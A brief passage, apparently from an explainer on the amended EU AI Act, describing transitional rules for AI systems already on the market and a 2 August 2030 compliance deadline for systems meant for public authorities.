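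Some systems will have longer to comply. Under the amended law, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems on the market before the rules apply are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.
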